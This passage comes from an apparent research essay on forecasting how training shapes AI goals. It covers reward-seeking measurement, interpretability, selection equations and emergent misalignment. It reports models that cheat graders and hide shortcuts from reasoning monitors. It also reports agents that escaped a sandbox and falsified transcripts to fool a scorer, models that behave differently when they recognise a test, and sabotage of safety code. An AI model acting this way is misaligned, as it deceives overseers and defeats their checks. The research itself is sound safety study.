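Size alone explains little. Olmo 3 is smaller than gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and showed almost no gap until Redwood taught it to cheat. The documents in that experiment were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

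The method may also have failed on Olmo. Vigji trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints. This difference can't fully explain the Olmo result, because adapters worked on gpt-oss-120b. But the method is hard to get right. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times, and their models sometimes recited the new facts when asked but didn't use them when writing code. They warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the set-up was poor. The Olmo result would be stronger evidence if the same set-up could detect an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader. Vigji has published the code, the documents and every output, so other researchers can investigate.

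For now, the amount of reinforcement learning and the earlier training on good conduct seem the most likely explanations, but nobody can separate their effects without running the method on more models.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Anthropic has found traces of the grader there, according to the safety reports that Højmark and colleagues review. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the pattern had been influencing what the model did.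 These findings don't measure reward-seeking itself, because a model can take account of a grader without putting it ahead of the user.

Nobody has derived a full account of a model's goals from such traces, and two of the largest teams in the field no longer treat a complete account as their main aim. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Smith and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. The team judged its progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but later decided that this had taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from practical tasks, such as testing their prediction that a classifier built on a few of these features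 would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a passage from the team's post about another limitation, that existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments.

The team's favourite example of what does work comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group found a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this simple technique worked better than complicated ones. The 8% is a useful warning that the 0% was wrong, but it measures the behaviour of an altered model, and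 similar steering at OpenAI had mixed results.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that researchers who always ask how their work will be useful rarely make deep discoveries, and noted that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The second view is sensible for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour next year. But meeting a requirement to predict goals before training takes the kind of general knowledge that the first commenter fears people will stop looking for.

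Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach. Meanwhile, what models write is becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team still aims to do basic research on how models generalise, and it wants to anticipate how training will shape future models.

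Translating activity into ordinary text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns a pattern of activity into a written description. The description has to preserve enough information to rebuild the original pattern, but it can still mislead the person who reads it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, this tool revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of another tool, which picks out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translating activity into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

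These tools mostly show what a model is representing at a given moment. To identify a goal, researchers would have to combine many such readings from different situations, and they don't yet agree on how to do that.

### What a good instrument would have to do

Every method described so far has its own weaknesses, so a good instrument should agree with others that work differently. For one series of checkpoints, researchers could measure the contrastive gap, the strength of the model's internal representation of its grader, and how often translated activity mentions grading. If all three rose together, flaws in the documents or the translation tool would be unlikely to explain the result. If they diverged, researchers would learn that the three methods were not measuring the same thing.

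Researchers can also test their instruments on a model whose goal they already know. Anthropic once trained a model to exploit flaws in its grader and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth could question the model but not inspect its weights or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have released a similar model for anyone to practise on. But a goal that researchers plant with a little extra training may be shallower than one that develops over months of reinforcement learning, so an instrument that finds the first may not find the second in a frontier model.

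The instrument also has to work on a model that has learned about it. When METR and Redwood investigated the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July, they relied mainly on what the agents had written. The agents expected a scorer to read those transcripts and had looked for ways to falsify them, as Henry recounts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts it had missed. The contrastive method avoids suspicious prompts, but it relies on the model believing its training documents. Højmark and colleagues are unsure that models will continue to do so. Apollo has put the documents online, according to the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, so a future model could learn about the trick during pretraining. Reading activations doesn't require the model to believe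 anything false, but a model could still be in a different internal state during a test than in ordinary use.

Finally, a theory needs a number to forecast, and the contrastive gap is a reasonable candidate. Someone with a theory could have tried to predict the log-odds gap of 4.2 from the early o3 checkpoint and the plan for the rest of its training, before anyone measured it. Nobody has made such a forecast, but Sun, Conmy and Engels did something similar for a smaller change in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They studied the stage in which Olmo-3-7B learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, they compared the model's activity on the two answers and calculated how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with a particular value. They used these calculations to predict how the training would change the model's values, without doing the training. The rank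 correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.741, where 1 would mean that the predicted order of the changes was exactly right and 0 that there was no relation. A developer who knows the order still doesn't know how large each change will be. Like Steinhardt's proposed predictor, the calculation also needs an existing model.

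## How reinforcement learning makes traits more or less common

Forecasting how far o3's gap would grow would have required a rule for how each reinforcement learning update changes a disposition. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed several such rules, most of them modelled on natural selection, with the answers a model might give as the population. Each update makes some answers more common and others rarer. A trait is any property of those answers, or of the internal activity behind them, that researchers can measure throughout training.

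### Patterns that get themselves selected

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post from Redwood Research, describes an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that make certain actions more likely. A robot might have one that makes it reach for litter whenever it sees some. If reaching for litter earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits responsible, and the pattern gains influence over what the robot does. On this account, a pattern becomes more common to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. How common it ends up also depends on how likely it was at the start, which the post calls its implicit prior.

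A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another AI model. Wanting correct code is a good way to earn this reward but not the best, because some tests contain errors and the scoring model has biases. Wanting a high number in the training log also earns reward, as long as the agent raises the number by passing tests. If it edits the log instead, the reward used in training doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the motivation.

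Very different AIs could earn the maximum reward. One might care about reward itself. Another might want something far in the future, such as many paperclips, and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it. A third might have no overall aim, only separate habits that each suit one kind of task. All three would behave alike in training, though some tests could distinguish them. If developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful, the reward-seeker would accept. An AI that cared more about its influence after deployment would refuse, in case accepting led the developers to retrain it. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons in a similar way, considering how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour.

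An AI with the motivation that developers intend usually gets less than the maximum reward, because graders make mistakes and an AI that always follows instructions loses reward wherever disobeying would earn more. But training rarely reaches the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using cheats that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

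So the prior matters, but the post can only list considerations that favour different motivations. Simplicity might favour reward-seeking, since one general motive can replace many special ones. Scheming might be likely because so many long-term goals would lead to it. Habits need less reasoning, which favours them if training penalises slow answers. The post attaches no numbers to any of these, so a developer can use it to work out which motivations could survive training, but not which one to expect.

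### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before an update, and P′(y) the probability afterwards. Let s(y) be 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level, T, is the average of s. The ratio ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y) measures how much more or less likely the update made that answer. After the update, the trait's level is

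T′ = Σ P′(y) × s(y) = Σ P(y) × ω(y) × s(y) = average of (ω × s)

where the average is over answers from the old model. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and T is equal to (average of ω) × (average of s). Subtracting it gives

T′ − T = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance of ω and s. It is positive when the update favours answers that show the trait, and negative when it favours answers that don't.

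Suppose the adviser opens 10% of its answers with a compliment. Most compliments in its pretraining text came from patient tutors, so answers that begin this way also tend to be more careful. The grader scores only accuracy, and it gives these answers 0.8 on average and the others 0.5. Suppose also that each round of training changes the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward. The average reward is

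0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

so ω averages 0.8/0.53 ≈ 1.51 for answers with a compliment and 0.5/0.53 ≈ 0.94 for the rest. The average of ω × s is 0.1 × 1.51 = 0.151, and the covariance is 0.151 − 0.1 = 0.051. Compliments therefore rise from 10% to 15.1% of answers. The same calculation takes them to 22.1% after the next round, although the grader has never rewarded a compliment.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes. Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding the foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, many had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Biologists have since pointed out that his foxes came from fur farms where some of these features already existed. That fits the equation, which only describes how existing variation becomes more or less common.

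In the example, each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Compliments that start at 10% of answers become the majority after five rounds. If they started at one answer in a million, they would need about thirty rounds, so rarity alone would only delay them. A trait with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the probability of a trait appearing is rarely exactly zero. But training uses only the answers that are sampled. If developers sample 10,000 answers in each round, a trait that appears in one in a million answers will turn up about once in a hundred rounds, and until it does, its reward can't affect the training directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar argument that what a model happens to try during training determines which of its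 possible motives the reward function ever evaluates.

### What the starting model contributes

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) provides direct evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns learned in pretraining. The study trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, in which some solutions were written as computer code and others in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning, the models used one format almost exclusively. Which format they used depended partly on model size, with smaller models tending towards code and larger ones towards ordinary language, even when both had learned from the same mixture. The data and the reward were therefore not enough to predict which format a model would favour.

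Reinforcement learning can do more than amplify traits a model already has. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, studied an artificial task in which they knew exactly what pretraining had contained, and argue that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that the strange and seemingly meaningless language in some models' written reasoning appeared when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that nobody could draw out of the starting model. Perhaps the starting model is a better guide to the result when training rewards something it can already do than when the task is new. If so, forecasts would be least reliable for frontier models, which developers train on the hardest tasks.

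Even when two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting model can decide between them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in July 2026 by the research group Geodesic, explains how. Its imaginary AI chooses among three actions, each with an adjustable number that determines its probability. An update changes that number in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

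Suppose honest work and cheating both get a reward of 1, and failure gets 0. The AI starts out working honestly 30% of the time, cheating 10% and failing 60%. The average reward is then 0.4, so the reward for honest work and for cheating is 0.6 above average. Multiplying by how often each behavior occurs gives an update of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for honest work and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for cheating. With a step size of 1, the ratio of honest work to cheating rises from 3 to about 3.4, and it keeps growing as training continues, which Geodesic calls a rich-get-richer effect.

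Under the rule in the compliment example, where probabilities change in proportion to reward, the ratio would have stayed at 3 throughout training. Both rules make rewarded answers more common, but they give different forecasts from the same starting model and rewards. A theory therefore has to account for how the training algorithm computes ω as well as which answers the grader rewards.

Chance also affects which traits become more common, because real training estimates each update from a limited sample. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely and equally rewarded actions could end up strongly favouring either one, depending on which appeared in the first few samples. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced this effect.

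Geodesic also considers a cheat that earns more reward than honest work. Its AI can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, but the cheat always works. If cheating starts out rare enough, the AI first learns to work honestly and switches to cheating only after more training. The proportional rule gives a rough idea of the timing. Each round multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest work by 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the ratio starts at one to a thousand, cheating still makes up less than 1% of the successful methods after ten rounds. It overtakes honest work by round 31 and makes up about 88% after round 40. A developer who tested the model at round ten would have little reason to worry, and would be badly wrong about round 40 unless they knew the ratio of the rewards.

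Another simulation models the problem of the two advisers. An aligned and a misaligned way of thinking earn the same reward, and training strengthens both. Whichever was more common at the start remains more common, and so determines how the AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. Forecasting the adviser's behaviour would therefore require measuring which way of thinking was more common before reinforcement learning started. Brown and Young (2026) investigate behaviour in unfamiliar situations by experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

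The same post raises a more hopeful possibility. An AI that behaves well only as part of a scheme may sometimes defect by mistake during training. Training would then reward the scheming motive slightly less than an honest one, and the honest motive could become more common even if it started out rare.

Geodesic says that toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way. The simulations involve one task and only three actions or ways of thinking, and their exact course depends on how the AI turns its parameters into probabilities. One experiment on language models produced similar effects, but researchers built its starting mixtures by hand.

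### Following hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on real models. They began with a toy policy that had 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation requires. Because the equation follows from the definitions, this result tested the calculations more than it tested a theory.

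The researchers then used multiple-choice arithmetic to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Some runs had no hints. In the others, each question came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D," and the hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. The researchers did three runs for every condition.

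The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions. They gave the model each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and calculated how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The effect stayed near zero in models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 would mean that the model always followed the hint.

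The cut-off makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A hint that is right half the time helps a model that can't yet do the sums. This also makes it doubtful that the result should be called hitchhiking. The compliments in the earlier example only accompanied good answers, whereas following a 90% accurate hint causes most of the answers to be correct. The grader was rewarding a shortcut the model had found, which no one had intended.

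The equation can't distinguish these cases, because a trait that earns reward and a trait that merely accompanies it can have the same covariance. Developers would need to know which kind of trait they had before choosing a remedy. They could stop the adviser's compliments from spreading by adding careful answers without compliments, but they could discourage hint-following only by making hints less useful or arithmetic easier to learn.

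Traits can spread through even less obvious connections. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge model with a particular persona scored a student model's strings of numbers, and the student picked up a trait of the judge through the scores. The student's outputs had changed very little overall by the end, so a developer who looked only for large changes would have missed the transfer.

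In their last experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a network. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which has about two billion weights, on school mathematics problems. Using a sparse autoencoder, they identified 32,768 features of the network's activity and chose 15 to follow: five associated with high reward before training, five with low reward, and five with almost no connection to reward. Internal traits pose an extra difficulty because an update can change how strongly the same answer activates a feature. The full Price equation has a second term for such changes, which the researchers made zero by freezing the part of the network they measured. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in a real training run.

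Over 20 updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Features initially associated with high reward generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. The researchers measured these associations before training, so this part of the result is close to a forecast. It gave the direction of change for most features, but not the size.

### From accounting to forecasting

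Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the close agreement between the estimates and the measurements doesn't show that the equation can forecast training. Soubki and colleagues trained the model one step, measured how much more likely the new version was to give the old version's answers, and used these ratios to calculate how much the trait had changed. They describe the equation as an accounting mechanism, not a forecasting method. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise treats the Price equation as an accounting relation rather than a law of evolution.

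To forecast, researchers need what mathematicians call a closure, a rule that gives ω from facts available before the update. In the compliment example, the closure was the assumption that probabilities change in proportion to reward. This was enough to predict the first round, but predicting the second also required the two average rewards to stay at 0.8 and 0.5, which they probably wouldn't in a real run. As the adviser improved, its answers without compliments would become more careful too. If their average reward reached 0.8 by the end of the second round, compliments would stay at 22.1%. In the experiment on internal features, most of the chosen features levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extending the early trend would have overestimated the change.

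Animal breeders have used a closure, a rule that forecasts a trait's average without tracking every gene, for about a century. If a herd averages 8,000 litres of milk a year and the breeder keeps only cows that average 9,000, the next generation's expected gain is the 1,000-litre difference multiplied by the heritability, the share of the variation that passes to offspring. With a heritability of 0.3, the forecast is 8,300 litres. The rule works well for a generation or so but less well over many, because selection changes the variation that remains. A similar rule for language models might forecast the next hundred updates much better than the next hundred thousand. Developers could use it to stop a training run that was going wrong, but it would not predict the finished model's goals before training began.

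In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published another approach, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Measuring these pressures during a run would not be forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know them in advance. But the framework also predicts that if developers make training more varied while keeping total computing power fixed, strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, should become more common.

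Anyone comparing two training plans could use that prediction before running either, so it partly avoids the limit on the Price equation. In this form, it gives the direction of the change but not its size.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, gives an argument for the same prediction. A model can earn high rewards without thinking about reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise the best action for every situation in training. The post analyses when training would instead favour a model that habitually reasons about its reward and acts accordingly.

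Its toy model sorts every attempt at a task into those where the AI reasoned about reward and those where it relied on skills specific to the task. Whichever approach succeeds more often becomes more common, and each approach also improves the more the AI uses it. Three quantities determine the outcome:

- The skill gap is how much better the AI does at the start when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't.
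- Learnability is how fast each approach improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment helps in the others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete local skills if it starts ahead and they don't catch up too quickly. It can also do so from an equal start if the AI gets better at it much faster than at the local skills.

More environments tip the balance through transfer. In the toy model, benefits from different environments simply add up. If practice in one environment brings a fraction c of the same benefit in each of the others, then training on N similar environments at once speeds up learning by a factor of

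1 + c × (N − 1)

In a set of 50 coding environments, one grader might reward long comments, another might fail to penalize slow code, and so on. Knowing one grader's quirk hardly helps with the next, so c might be 0.02 for such local tricks, which gives a factor of about 2. The skill of working out what a grader rewards could carry over much better, and a c of 0.3 would give a factor of 15.7. These values are invented, but with similar ones, reward-seeking would improve far faster than the local tricks.

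Total computing power also matters, because it limits how many attempts a model can make in each environment. Ten thousand attempts allow 1,000 in each of ten environments, which is enough to learn most graders' quirks one by one, but only ten in each of 1,000 environments.

In the post's simulations, the less often the AI reasoned about reward at first, the more training environments it took for reward-seeking to dominate. This relationship was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which would make it a scaling law for a disposition. It held when the simulated environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as the skills specific to each environment.

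The post acknowledges that it makes several simplifying assumptions. One is that every attempt falls into one of two groups. Another is that getting better at the task itself doesn't improve the AI's performance when it reasons about reward. This is unrealistic, because an AI that knows what the grader wants still has to write the code. The post also assumes that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and that the AI trains on all the environments together instead of moving from easy ones to hard ones. The hope is that, as in a gas, most details average out and a few quantities determine the outcome of training, but experiments haven't yet shown that these three are the right ones.

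One reader of the post raised two good objections. The first is that reasoning about reward takes extra work, so an AI that needs the local skill anyway may do better to improve that skill than to learn a second one. The second is that arithmetic also carries over between environments, so this isn't unique to reward-seeking.

The second objection seems more serious to me because wanting to help the user also applies in every environment. Variety alone is no reason to expect the approval-seeking adviser rather than the helpful one. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness only where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, or where the task doesn't make clear what counts as success. The prediction about varied training may therefore depend heavily on how many environments have flawed graders.

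Existing evidence doesn't separate the effect of varied training from the effect of flawed graders. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments that all allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, also cheated in environments with a different structure, and sought reward more often than before. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Because the training was varied and the graders were flawed, either could be responsible. The contrastive results for o3 and vigji's results for Olmo 3 can't isolate the effect of variety either, because the two training runs differed in too many other ways.

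A cleaner test would give copies of one model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, some on ten environments and others on a thousand. Half of each group would train with accurate graders and half with flawed ones. The researchers would write down the contrastive gaps they expected beforehand. If variety mattered only with flawed graders, developers could keep adding environments and focus on improving the graders.

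### A penalty that taught silence

Selection can also explain a result that Google reported in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

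A small example with invented numbers shows why we might expect this. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are honest work, which earns 0.6 on average. Another 30% take a shortcut and mention it in the reasoning, and 10% take a shortcut silently. Shortcuts would earn 0.9, but a penalty reduces this to 0.4 when the reasoning mentions them. If training changes probabilities in proportion to reward, the answers develop like this:

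| Rounds of training | Honest work | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| 2 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 3 | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The total rate of shortcuts has risen slightly, from 40% to about 42%, and it will keep rising because shortcuts that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning now earn more reward than any other behavior. A developer who read only the reasoning would see shortcuts fall from 30% to 9% and conclude that the penalty was working.

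Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. In the example, the measure of the trait has to detect the shortcut itself, because penalizing only the admission will train the model to take the shortcut without admitting it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports the same problem in experiments with models of 135 million to 8 billion weights. The cheating monitor made systematic errors, and when it supplied a penalty, the models learned to cheat in ways it didn't detect.

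Cloud's alternative leaves the monitor out of the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating. When the monitor flags an answer, training on that answer can change only a set of extra weights, which the developers later delete. Deleting them removes much or all of the cheating but keeps the improvement on the intended task. Developers can thus control where a trait forms without having to predict how common it will be.

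Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But even reasoning that nobody penalises may become harder to follow as training rewards better performance. Koller proves that developers can't limit language drift during this kind of training without also limiting the reward a model can expect to earn.

Interventions like these act on behaviour, and their effect on motives is harder to predict. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) recommends asking whether any change to training affects a model's actions or the motivations behind them, and urges humility about predicting the effect on motivations. Google's penalty could have changed only what the model wrote down, leaving its reason for taking shortcuts untouched, or it could have strengthened a habit of considering who reads the reasoning, and the two percentages are consistent with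 either possibility.

Researchers had long warned against penalising written reasoning, so existing theory got the direction of this result right. But it could not have predicted the 36.4% figure, which depended on how often the model already took silent shortcuts and how much reward those shortcuts received. A forecast made from Google's training plan would have failed even with a perfect theory, because the plan didn't include a penalty on the reasoning. Before relying on any such forecast, developers would have to check that the rewards in the actual run matched the plan.

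## How far trained behaviour carries over to new situations and larger models

Suppose a training run follows its plan exactly, and a forecaster correctly predicts how often the adviser will flatter people who ask about recipes and spreadsheets. The forecaster still doesn't know what the adviser will say to the user with the ruinous business plan. Carlsmith's science of generalisation would have to cover the step from what training rewarded to what the model does elsewhere. Since early 2025, experiments on this step have repeatedly surprised the people who ran them.

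### Insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which a user with little apparent knowledge of programming asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. After this training the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

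Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes the control experiments in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team replaced the insecure code with correct code, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when the user had asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security. So it mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone, not just that the code was insecure.

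The team also asked people who had not been told the result to predict it, and they failed to. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting answers. Evans knows of no earlier theory or argument that implied the result. A theory of goal formation would have to predict results of this kind better than these experts did.

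A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives a partial explanation. It compares two solutions that a network can learn from narrowly harmful data: behaving badly in general, or behaving badly only on the training topic. The general solution fits the data better and is less affected by small changes to the network. To get networks to learn the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. This resembles the comparison of simple and complicated solutions in singular learning theory, except that here the researchers measured both solutions after training had produced them.

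### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, came closer to a forecast. Before harmful fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity. They measured how far its activity on each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to those 822 prompts for evil, from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training average tended to get more evil answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the fine-tuning had created the pattern.

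The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method would forecast in practice. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the layer beforehand. The method ranks questions by risk but doesn't predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment, or how much. Still, it uses only what is available before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

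Small details of the training data can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Someone forecasting from a summary of the training plan ("financial advice, first bad, then good") would not have known that answer length mattered.

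It also matters which behaviours a forecast covers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. We couldn't know from a forecast of "5% misaligned" whether the adviser would flatter people or tell them to take sleeping pills.

### When a model learns to cheat

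Developers do reward cheating by accident, whereas nobody accidentally trains a model to write insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, some of which it could cheat.

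The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When MacDiarmid and colleagues had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. They had reason to look for this kind of spread because of the insecure-code result, but they could not use that result to calculate how far it would go.

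*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that the bad behaviour is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, Anthropic's model still cheated almost all the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a strict instruction not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, plausibly because a model that cheats against orders is learning to disobey, while one that cheats with permission is still following instructions.

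This result is a problem for any theory that tracks only rewards and actions. Two runs with nearly the same cheating and nearly the same reward can produce models that behave very differently in other situations because one sentence in the prompt differed. Researchers could use the equations for how traits spread to describe the growth of cheating in both runs, but they wouldn't see the difference unless they had thought to track the right trait.

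Developers also can't easily tell in advance which inoculation prompt will work. Anthropic found that prompts which strongly elicit a behaviour tend to be better at inoculating against it, but the relationship is noisy, and in some cases longer training weakened the protection. A co-inventor of the technique writes in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that the successful prompts, which included "You are a malicious evil assistant", were surprisingly simple.

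*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested what looks like a more thorough version of inoculation prompting. It trained a model on documents until the model believed that cheating is compatible with being aligned, rather than giving permission to cheat in the prompt. The model kept this belief in debate and under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating less harshly. But the belief did not protect it from misalignment, whereas inoculation prompts reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never cheated. A forecaster who expected the same belief to have the same effect would have been wrong.

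Other groups have had trouble reproducing the spread. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on models that anyone can download. Their models misbehaved at low rates with wide margins of error, so the experiment provided little evidence about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports that models can also learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming broadly malicious. Cheating therefore leads to broader misbehaviour in only some training set-ups, and no one has a rule for predicting which.

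### The assistant as a character

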